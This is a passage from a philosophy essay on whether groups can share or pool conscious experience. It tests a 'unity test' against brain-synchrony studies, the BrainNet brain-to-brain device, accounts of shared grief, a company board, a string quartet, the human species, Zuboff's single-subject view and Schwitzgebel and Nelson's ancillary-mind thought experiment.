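2. The philosopher Andy Clark argued that this activity is too fast to extend outside the head, because the body passes on only slower signals.
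3. Hyperscanning studies have found synchrony between brains even in the gamma band, which contains the fastest rhythms they usually measure.
4. So speed is no reason to confine the basis of consciousness to a single brain.

Valencia and Froese suggest that two people could have one and the same unfolding experience without merging into one person. This would be experience-sharing. Each would presumably also have experiences that the other lacked, such as a view from a different chair. As with a pain shared by the Hogan twins, this would probably be partial unity, and so a counterexample to the unity test.

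In a flight-simulator study, the brain activity of pilots and co-pilots was more densely linked during take-off and landing, when they had to cooperate, than during cruising. The links were not significant in pairs matched at random. In another study, which used a cooperation game, brain synchrony was higher when people believed they were playing with a human than when they believed they were playing with a computer, although their partner was the same person both times.

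The second study poses a problem for the proposal. Each player's partner was the same person in both conditions, so the difference began with what the player believed. Players may have responded more closely to a partner they thought was human, which would be a real change in how they interacted. But they may also just have paid more attention to the game.

Gamma synchrony is also a weak answer to Clark's objection that the connection between people is slow. Two brains can have matching fast rhythms without exchanging fast signals, just as two accurate watches can tick together without sending each other anything. *Socializing Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2021) rules out direct coupling between two people's brains because no nerves connect them, and suggests that synchrony comes from common sensory input and coordinated movement. Valencia and Froese reply that the slow rhythms of social interaction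 might organise faster ones in both brains, as slow rhythms do within a single brain. This could explain why the fast rhythms match, but the connection between the people would still be slow.

Synchrony also has a limitation as a sign of shared experience. In *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses* (2024), Varlet and Grootswagers simulated hyperscanning by combining recordings of people looking at objects. Pairs appeared about equally synchronised whether the two people had seen the same object or different ones. If synchrony can be high when two people see different things, it is poor evidence of a single experience. Synchrony isn't enough for consciousness within one brain either, since epileptic seizures involve abnormal synchrony and often cause loss of consciousness.

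Valencia and Froese predict that people will feel a stronger sense of sharing an experience when their brains are more integrated. *Making new connections* (2026) provides some support for this. Pairs of people talked and then rated how connected they felt. Their ratings were associated with synchrony in the default mode network, a set of brain areas involved in thinking about oneself and other people (β = 0.874, p = 0.015). The ratings were not significantly associated with synchrony in three other networks, but the estimate for one of these was almost as large (β = 0.785) and came from fewer pairs, so the study doesn't clearly show that the association is specific to the default mode network.

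This correlation doesn't show what causes the feeling. Valencia and Froese therefore propose passing weak alternating currents through two people's scalps to increase or reduce the synchrony between their brains, and asking them how connected they feel. Earlier attempts to change people's coordination this way had mixed results. In one experiment, stimulating two people in step at 20 cycles a second helped them tap their fingers together, but a later experiment did not find the same benefit.

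A successful experiment would show that stimulation can affect how connected people feel, but each person could still have a separate feeling of connection, as two people might after a glass of wine. *Integrating neural, physiological, and interoceptive measures in social interaction* (2026) points out that two people's brain activity may align while their emotions differ.

*From Micro to Macro* (2022) goes further than Valencia and Froese, suggesting that synchrony could combine people's consciousness once a group passes some critical point and becomes a single functional unit. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows where that point is. Without a way to identify it, we can't use the hypothesis to determine which groups have combined consciousness.

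### Sending signals between brains

Roelofs's example of Anna and Ben requires a device that connects two brains directly. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) describes a very simple device of this kind that needs no surgery. Groups of three people used it to play a game like Tetris without speaking.

1. Two senders see a falling block and the gap it has to fill, and each decides whether the block should be rotated.
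2. Each sender looks at one of two lights, which flashes 17 times a second for "yes" or 15 times for "no". Electrodes on the scalp detect the matching rhythm over about ten seconds.
3. A computer passes each answer to a magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head. For "yes", the pulse is strong enough to make the receiver see a flash of light. For "no", it is too weak.
4. The receiver, who can't see the gap, uses the same kind of lights to choose whether to rotate the block.
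5. The senders see the result and can send a second answer.

Five groups played 16 rounds each and placed the block correctly 81.25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The software was programmed to send the wrong answer from one sender in 10 of the 16 rounds, and receivers learned to rely more on the other sender. Perfect communication would give 1 bit of mutual information between a receiver's decisions and a sender's. The measured value was 0.336 bits for the reliable sender and 0.051 bits for the unreliable one.

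Each sender could transmit only one bit at a time. For safety, the experimenters left eight seconds between pulses, so sending both answers took about 18 seconds, or roughly nine seconds per bit.

The connection between the hemispheres of BT, the patient who kept about a tenth of the corpus callosum, is far greater than BrainNet's. A whole corpus callosum has at least 200 million fibres, so if they are evenly spread, BT has about 20 million left. As an illustration, if each fibre carried one independent bit a second, BT's connection would be nearly 200 million times faster than BrainNet. The real figure could be very different, since many fibres may carry similar information, but even if this estimate were a thousand times too high, BT's connection would still be nearly 200,000 times faster.

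The connections also differ in kind. BT's remaining fibres carry signals in both directions between brain areas that had been connected since childhood. BrainNet gives the receiver a new experience, a flash, unlike the sender's experience of seeing a gap. The flash works much like a tap on the shoulder. The receiver knows what it means because the experimenters have explained the code, and a prompt on the screen shows whose answer it is.

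BrainNet therefore provides a small amount of access unity, since the receiver can combine two people's answers and act on them. It gives no evidence of pooled or group-level experience. Greater speed alone wouldn't change this, because speech is much faster than BrainNet and doesn't seem to unify people's experiences. As with Anna and Ben's implants, we would need some reason to think the device had joined two experiences rather than just caused a new one.

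### Sharing a grief

Philosophers have also asked how group experience feels to the group's members. The German philosopher Max Scheler described two parents grieving for their dead child and suggested that they feel the same sorrow. Phenomenologists, who study experience from the first-person point of view, disagree about what "the same" means here.

Hans Bernhard Schmid takes the idea of shared feeling literally, arguing that when people share a feeling, there can be a single feeling that belongs to all of them. He also thinks a group can have plural self-awareness. When I am sad, I am normally aware of the sadness as mine without thinking about myself. Schmid holds that people can be aware of a feeling as "ours" in an equally basic way, and that this awareness helps make them a group.

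Schmid's proposal that the parents have a single sorrow between them also implies that people can share an experience. It conflicts with the unity test for the same reason as Valencia and Froese's proposal, though it doesn't rely on brain recordings.

Dan Zahavi argues that sharing an experience requires distinct subjects. Two parents can grieve together only if each is aware of the other as someone else. If they fused into a single subject, there would be nobody to share the grief with. Zahavi also thinks that every experience has a first-person character, which gives whoever has it a minimal self that doesn't depend on belonging to a group. People become a "we" by relating to each other as "you" and by identifying with the group.

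The need for distinct subjects is a good objection to fusion, but it doesn't refute Schmid, who can say that there are two subjects and one feeling. To rule that out, Zahavi needs the further claim that an experience's first-person character ties it to only one subject. This claim is very close to exclusivity, which Roelofs disputes. But Roelofs's defence of sharing doesn't straightforwardly help Schmid, because it is designed for subjects that overlap, and the parents have no parts in common.

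In a 2005 essay on collective consciousness, Kay Mathiesen holds that people can form a collective subject by taking up the group's point of view, so that each of them thinks as one of "us". This doesn't require a further mind with its own experiences. For example, a judge who voted against a decision might still explain what "we" decided and why. The judge is still the one thinking, but from the court's point of view.

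This kind of collective subject may help explain how groups hold views and act on them, but it isn't a subject in the sense the unity test requires. In Mathiesen's account, all the experiences can belong to individual members, and one member's experiences need not be unified with another's.

### What "we" can show

In *The phenomenality and intentional structure of we-experiences*, Salice (2020) explains how feelings could be shared without being a single feeling. Suppose you and I watch a film together and both enjoy it. Salice thinks that we each experience the enjoyment as ours, because we each understand ourselves as members of the same group. For the enjoyment to be shared, it isn't enough that each of us enjoys the film and knows that the other does, because that could also be true of me and an irritating stranger in the next seat.

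On Salice's account, there are two experiences, and each is the kind of experience it is partly because of the other. Similarly, neither spouse in a marriage could be a spouse without the other, but they are still two people. The account can therefore explain why watching a film together feels different from watching it next to a stranger, without implying that there is anything it is like to have both people's enjoyment at once.

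Salice also describes what he calls bad cases. I may think of us as a group and feel that we are enjoying the film together, while you have never thought of us that way. I then mistakenly experience my enjoyment as ours. A sincere report of a "we" feeling is therefore good evidence of how things seem to the speaker, but weaker evidence that anyone else feels the same. Matching reports given independently by several people are better evidence that they all have such a feeling, but they don't show that there is only one feeling or that their feelings are unified.

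Individual reports can suggest where to look for pooled experience, but they can't establish that it exists. People who have it may not notice anything unusual. In Roelofs's example, Anna doesn't hear Ben's bell even when her experience of the door is unified with his experience of the bell. If she did report a strange sense of his experience, she might only be imagining it, as people can imagine sensing the experience of a parent who has died.

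The most relevant report of a group-level experience would come from the group itself, since the experience would belong to the group. Groups do issue statements about their feelings, as when a company announces that it is saddened by an accident. Such a statement is some evidence of access unity, because the people who write it can collect information from the whole company and agree on the wording. But they could write the same words whether or not the company felt anything.

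## Applying the test to a company, a team and a species

A company could announce that it was saddened by an accident without feeling anything, so we need some other way to assess the claim that it is sad. This procedure applies the unity test to a group:

1. Name the group and the time.
2. Say whether the claim is that the members' experiences are unified with one another (pooled experience) or that the group has an experience of its own (group-level experience).
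3. Give evidence of experience at that level.
4. Give evidence that the contents of the experiences are jointly available, by some route other than messages between members.
5. Check whether the supposed subject overlaps with others or shares experiences with them.
6. Count the subjects under each meaning of "subject".

Someone using the mind-first strategy would count minds before looking for experiences. Whether one starts with minds or with experiences, the answer depends partly on intuition or on a disputed theory.

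| Step | What can help | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Group and time | Membership lists, rotas, minutes | Whether things like computers are parts of the group |
| Evidence of experience | Members' own reports | For the group itself, which theory of consciousness is true |
| Joint availability | Blocking sight, sound and speech | Whether access shows phenomenal unity |
| Overlap | Anatomy and wiring | Exclusivity, and whether unity is transitive |
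| Count | The results of the other steps | What a subject is |

The procedure excludes messages because people can read the same email without having unified experiences. This is reasonable for claims about pooled experience, but may not be for claims about group-level experience. In Block's nation, the citizens' radio signals play the role of nerve impulses, so a functionalist would treat them as the nation's internal activity. If we excluded them because they were messages, we would be assuming that functionalism is false. For group-level experience, we should instead ask whether the messages do what a theory of consciousness requires.

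### A board decides on a recall

Suppose three directors have to decide whether their company should recall a heater. They all agree that it should recall a product if and only if the product has a fault that is both common and dangerous.

| | The fault is common | The fault is dangerous | Recall the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
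| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the board votes only on the two premises and applies the policy to the results, it will recall the heater, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't.

A board's judgement can differ from the judgement of most of its members on the same question. This is a good reason to say that the board has a view of its own, but not that it has an experience, because a spreadsheet could apply the board's voting rule to the same votes.

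Each director has experiences, but for the directors to have pooled experience, there would have to be something it is like to have those experiences together. Director 2 might see rain on the window while Director 3 hears somebody cough, but nothing suggests that there is anything it is like to have both experiences at once. The directors' information is jointly available only through messages, since no director could find out how another had voted without speech, gestures or paper.

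The minutes make the board's conclusions jointly available to it, and it can act on them by ordering the recall. If the claim is about group-level experience, we also have to ask whether it is like anything for the board to accept those conclusions. Watching the meeting more closely would not settle this, because the answer depends on the theory of consciousness we choose. List thinks typical organisations have little or no experience, whereas Schwitzgebel thinks materialists should be much more open to conscious groups.

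The board is also part of the company, so we have to check whether the two share experiences. According to Roelofs's blog post *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, a whole shares an experience with one of its parts to the extent that the experience controls, responds to and coordinates with what happens in the rest of the whole. My brain is part of both me and the solar system. I share its experiences because it controls what I do, but it has almost no effect on what the solar system does. If the board felt regret and that regret governed how the company behaved, the company would share it, and there would be two group-level subjects but only one stream of experience.

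This principle seems to have a strange consequence for small companies. If an owner runs a company alone and worries about its sales, the company may share the worry, provided the owner is part of the company. Roelofs could reply that the company shares it only to a limited extent, since its contracts and stock don't respond to the owner's moods. Anyone who finds even this absurd would need to restrict the principle.

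We have reason to count the three directors as three subjects, whether subjects are bundles of experiences, conscious minds, organisms or persons. The law may treat the company as a further person, but that gives us no reason to think it feels anything.

### One agent without one subject

Rovane (2014) argues that individual agency depends on rational unity. An agent with rational unity tries to keep its beliefs consistent, accept what follows from them, and do what seems best given everything it believes and values. This unity takes effort and will, so nobody has it simply by being born human. People can achieve it within a whole human life, within part of one, or across a group.

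The board would lack rational unity if it adopted the majority's answer to all three questions, because it would be refusing a recall that its own policy required. It could remove the conflict by basing the recall decision on its answers to the other two questions, or by discussing the danger again. If the directors regularly resolve such conflicts because they want the board to have coherent reasons for its decisions, the board is reasoning as one agent.

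Rovane thinks that members of a group agent usually stop being complete agents themselves. When Director 2 drafts the recall notice, she has to reason from the claim that the fault is dangerous, which she doesn't believe. That part of her thinking belongs to the board's point of view, and the rest may form an agent slightly smaller than a whole human being. Rovane therefore rejects List and Pettit's view that group agents are real but every human member remains a complete agent too. She makes an exception for the political communities that Rousseau and Rawls imagined, which leave their members intact as separate agents.

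Even if Rovane is right, the board could be one agent without being one subject. Rational unity is a relation between commitments, and the directors can unify their commitments by talking, even if no director's experiences are unified with another's.

One subject might also contain parts of two agents. Suppose Director 2 worries about her daughter's exam while drafting the notice. On Rovane's view, the drafting might belong to the board and the worry to the smaller agent. But there is something it is like for Director 2 to do both at once. If the same is true of her colleagues, the boardroom contains four agents and three bundles of unified experiences.

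### A quartet and a surgical team

The members of a string quartet respond to one another faster than a company's directors do, and without words. Suppose that during a chord, the second violinist hears that the cello is slightly flat and adjusts to match it. All four players may have very similar experiences of the chord, but the similarity can be explained by the fact that they are hearing the same sound and have rehearsed together for years. Shared surroundings and training are also enough to explain much of the resemblance that researchers have measured in other teams.

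An experimenter could look for a more direct connection by touching the cellist's ankle out of sight and asking the viola player where the touch was. The Hogan twins appear to pass tests of this kind, but we would not expect a quartet to. We would also expect the players to lose their coordination if they wore earplugs and couldn't see each other, so it seems to depend on behaviour and perception.

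A surgical team divides information between its members. When a patient starts to bleed, the surgeon might see the blood while the anaesthetist sees the blood pressure falling on a monitor. Before anyone speaks, the team has both pieces of information, but no member can combine them. The surgeon can combine them once the anaesthetist says that the pressure is falling. The surgeon's experience of seeing the blood is then unified with the surgeon's own experience of hearing those words, not with the anaesthetist's experience of seeing the monitor.

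Roelofs is more open to unity in close teams, and thinks that people who know each other's ways of thinking well and work closely together might exchange enough information for their experiences to be unified. If they don't exchange enough, they may differ only in degree from people who would, and the idea of unity may be too vague to give an answer in every case.

In a comment on the later blog post, Roelofs says that two well-trained people could control one robot together with little more unity than people have in ordinary social life. This seems closer to the truth about surgical teams. Training helps members predict one another, so they may need to exchange less information than beginners do. Smooth teamwork is therefore poor evidence that their experiences are unified.

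### How a social group could become a subject

Roelofs separates the question of whether the quartet's members have unified experiences from the question of whether the quartet has those experiences. *Combining Minds* distinguishes a basic sense of having an experience from a full sense. In the basic sense, a whole might have every experience that any of its parts has. Suppose one member of a philosophy department enjoys a talk and another is bored by it. The department would have both experiences in the basic sense. It would feel no conflict between them, because they would not be unified, and it might be unable to report either.

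For a social group such as the department to become a composite subject of the ordinary kind, and so have experiences in the full sense, its members' experiences would have to be linked into a unified experience that guided what the group did as a whole. Links alone might produce a unified experience that had no influence on the group's decisions, and a department might be well run without having any unified experience.

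Roelofs also considers what it would take for the members to become one person. According to Joanna Leidenhag's review of the 2019 book version of *Combining Minds*, Roelofs thinks two people's wills could become so closely related that each experienced the other as an extension of themselves. Their actions would then belong to both of them. The consciousness of the whole would be nothing over and above that of its parts, so there would be no third mind alongside the original two.

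In the blog post, Roelofs raises a problem for the unity test by imagining a human body with one conscious brain in its head and another in its foot. Roelofs says that if the brains jointly control the body, the whole has both sets of experiences, so there are three subjects. But the experiences in the head are not unified with those in the foot, so the whole would be a single subject with disunified experiences, which the Unity Thesis rules out.

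By the same reasoning, a quartet might be a fifth subject that shares its players' experiences to the extent that those experiences jointly control its playing. A defender of the Unity Thesis could reply that the quartet would have these experiences only in the basic sense, and restrict the thesis to subjects that have experiences in the full sense. Without some such restriction, a team's lack of unity would not rule out its being a subject.

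### The human species

Suppose the group is everyone alive at noon today, about eight billion people. The dead belong to the species too, but we have to leave them out because the unity test applies only to simultaneous experiences.

The species is a weaker candidate for group-level experience than a company or a country. It has no procedure for forming judgements and acting on them, so it isn't a group agent. Even if a body that sometimes claims to speak for humanity, such as the United Nations, had an experience, we would need a further reason to attribute that experience to the species.

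Most humans also have very little contact with one another. Even if everyone dealt with 10,000 other people, only about one in 800,000 possible pairs would ever have interacted. There is good reason not to lower the standard so far that watching the same live broadcast unifies two people's experiences. If unity is transitive, all the experiences of everyone watching a World Cup final, even unrelated ones such as toothaches, would then belong to a single stream of consciousness.

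Roelofs discusses a more radical possibility, that all the experiences in the universe are phenomenally unified. If phenomenal unity is fundamental, it is never vague. If the physical connections between people also differ only in degree from those inside a brain, then unity must either begin suddenly at an arbitrary degree of connection or exist everywhere.

Universal unity of this kind would have no effect on what anyone said or did. At most, we might each have a faint background sense that there was more to the world than we were experiencing. Roelofs calls the idea "grotesquely counterintuitive", but points out that no observation could refute it. It follows that no observation could support it either. If it were true, then by the unity test there would be a single subject whose experiences included ours and those of every other conscious animal, so the human species would not be a subject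 by itself.

### Zuboff's single subject

In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) also concludes that there is only one subject, but denies that our experiences have to be unified to belong to it. He asks you to imagine that you can temporarily numb your corpus callosum. You arrange for one hemisphere to hear a concert while the other studies some dull material. If a stroke had destroyed either hemisphere, you would have had the other one's experience. Zuboff concludes that you will have both experiences, though you won't have them together.

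In his view, an experience is yours because of its immediacy, the way it is directly present to whoever has it. Since every experience has this quality, he concludes that every experience is yours and that all conscious beings are the same person. Being integrated with your other experiences can reveal that an experience is yours, but doesn't make it yours. You have probably forgotten the fifth bite of your breakfast 38 days ago, but the experience of eating it was still yours. Kolak (2004), in *Identity borders*, similarly denies that divisions in the unity of consciousness have to separate one person from another.

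If Zuboff is right, the Unity Thesis is false and a lack of unity never separates subjects. On his view, the sufficiency claim is true, but only because all experiences belong to one subject.

An obvious objection is that you are not aware of other people's experiences. Nautilus' *Is Everyone the Same Person?* (2025) answers that you are not aware of your forgotten dreams either. If one subject can have experiences at different times without being able to connect them, perhaps it can also do so in different places. This shows the view is not obviously incoherent, but gives little reason to believe it.

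The main objection is that an experience is always immediate for somebody. Your headache is immediate for you, and mine is immediate for me. They share this quality, but that doesn't mean they share a subject, just as many things can be red without being the same thing. Nautilus replies that if we set aside our bodies, memories and personalities, each of us is only a featureless point of view, and nothing distinguishes yours from mine. But this doesn't show that they are one point of view, since two things can be exactly alike.

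Zuboff tries to show that location and material can't separate subjects. He imagines your brain and a perfect duplicate on the same table, both receiving the same stimulation. A scientist exchanges matching quarters of the brains, one pair at a time. No single exchange seems to move you to the other end of the table. But together the exchanges have the same result as swapping the whole brains, which would seem to move you. Zuboff concludes that there was only one subject all along. We could instead say that there were always two subjects, and that there may be no fact about which of them ended up where.

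Zuboff also has a statistical argument. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm out of about 200 million reached the egg first, and each of your ancestors needed the same kind of luck. On Zuboff's view, you needed no luck, because any conscious being would have been you. He compares your existence to finding a thousand coins that have all landed heads, which is good evidence that they are double-headed. The comparison works only if you were a candidate for existence who might have lost. If there was no such candidate before you existed, your existence may need no more explanation than the exact pattern of raindrops on a window.

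Even if we accepted Zuboff's view, we would still want to know which experiences occurred together. He agrees that belonging to one subject doesn't integrate them. His view also implies the same thing about a company, a quartet and eight people picked at random, so we can't use it to determine whether an organised group is special.

### The ancillary mind

If connections matter, we need to know how strong they must be. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, describe a system based on Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet and exchanges signals with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. If computers can be conscious, the number of minds in the system seems to depend on where the thinking happens and what the signals do.

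| Where the thinking happens | Signals | Number of minds |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph | The robots send raw sound and pictures | 1 |
| The robots | Aleph only passes signals on | 200 |
| Both | Thin, and the receiver has to interpret them | 201 |
| Both | So fast, rich and direct that it hardly matters where the thinking happens | 1 |
| Both | Between the last two cases | Indeterminate |

In one example, 20 robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen represent half the flowers as blue, and four represent 70 per cent as blue. Aleph might adopt the majority's figure of 50 per cent or the average of 54 per cent. It then sends the result back, and the four robots might change what they represent to match it.

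The board also has to resolve disagreements, but Director 2 can go on believing that the fault isn't dangerous after losing the vote, whereas Aleph's correction may replace a robot's own view of the field. A robot's actions can also originate with either the robot or Aleph. If the robot plans to pick one flower and Aleph plans for it to pick another, the robot follows the stronger plan.

When Aleph checks what a robot has perceived, it may be indeterminate whether Aleph is introspecting or communicating with someone else. The procedure for groups requires us to exclude messages between members, but in the ancillary mind there may be no fact about whether a signal is such a message or part of one mind's thinking.

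This indeterminacy would have practical consequences. If a robot threw itself into a volcano on Aleph's instructions, we might not be able to say whether someone had died or a larger being had sacrificed a limb. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that some real groups might be similarly indeterminate. If the United States is conscious, we may not have to find an exact point between it and a university where group consciousness stops, because consciousness might fade gradually as groups become less interconnected.

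### Links that would change the verdict

Faster email or a shared screen would increase the board's access unity, but each director would still have to read and interpret the messages. The same is true of a headset that let a surgeon hear the anaesthetist more clearly. These links give no new reason to think the members have pooled experience, though on some theories they might slightly strengthen the case for group-level experience.

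Links like Anna and Ben's radio implants would matter more. Suppose that implants let the viola player use what the cellist felt as directly as her own sensations, without first perceiving a sound or a movement. That would be some evidence that their experiences were unified, though the implants might only be causing a matching sensation in the viola player.

If the quartet's implants carried signals in both directions, as fast and rich as those in the most integrated version of the ancillary mind, it might no longer be clear whose thinking was whose. That would be a reason to count fewer than four minds, or to say that the number was indeterminate. If the players instead shared a piece of brain tissue that produced one sensation for all of them, there could still be four minds, but they would share an experience. If their other experiences remained separate, this would be partial unity and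 would refute the unity test.

For the species to pass the test, almost everyone would need implants connected to the others, perhaps through a central computer like Aleph. If unity is not transitive, connecting each person to the computer might still leave most people's experiences disunified from one another's.

Reversible links would help, because researchers could switch off Anna and Ben's implants and ask whether either remembered seeing the door while hearing the bell. But if only the pair had both experiences together, Anna and Ben might both have no memory of it after the implants were off.
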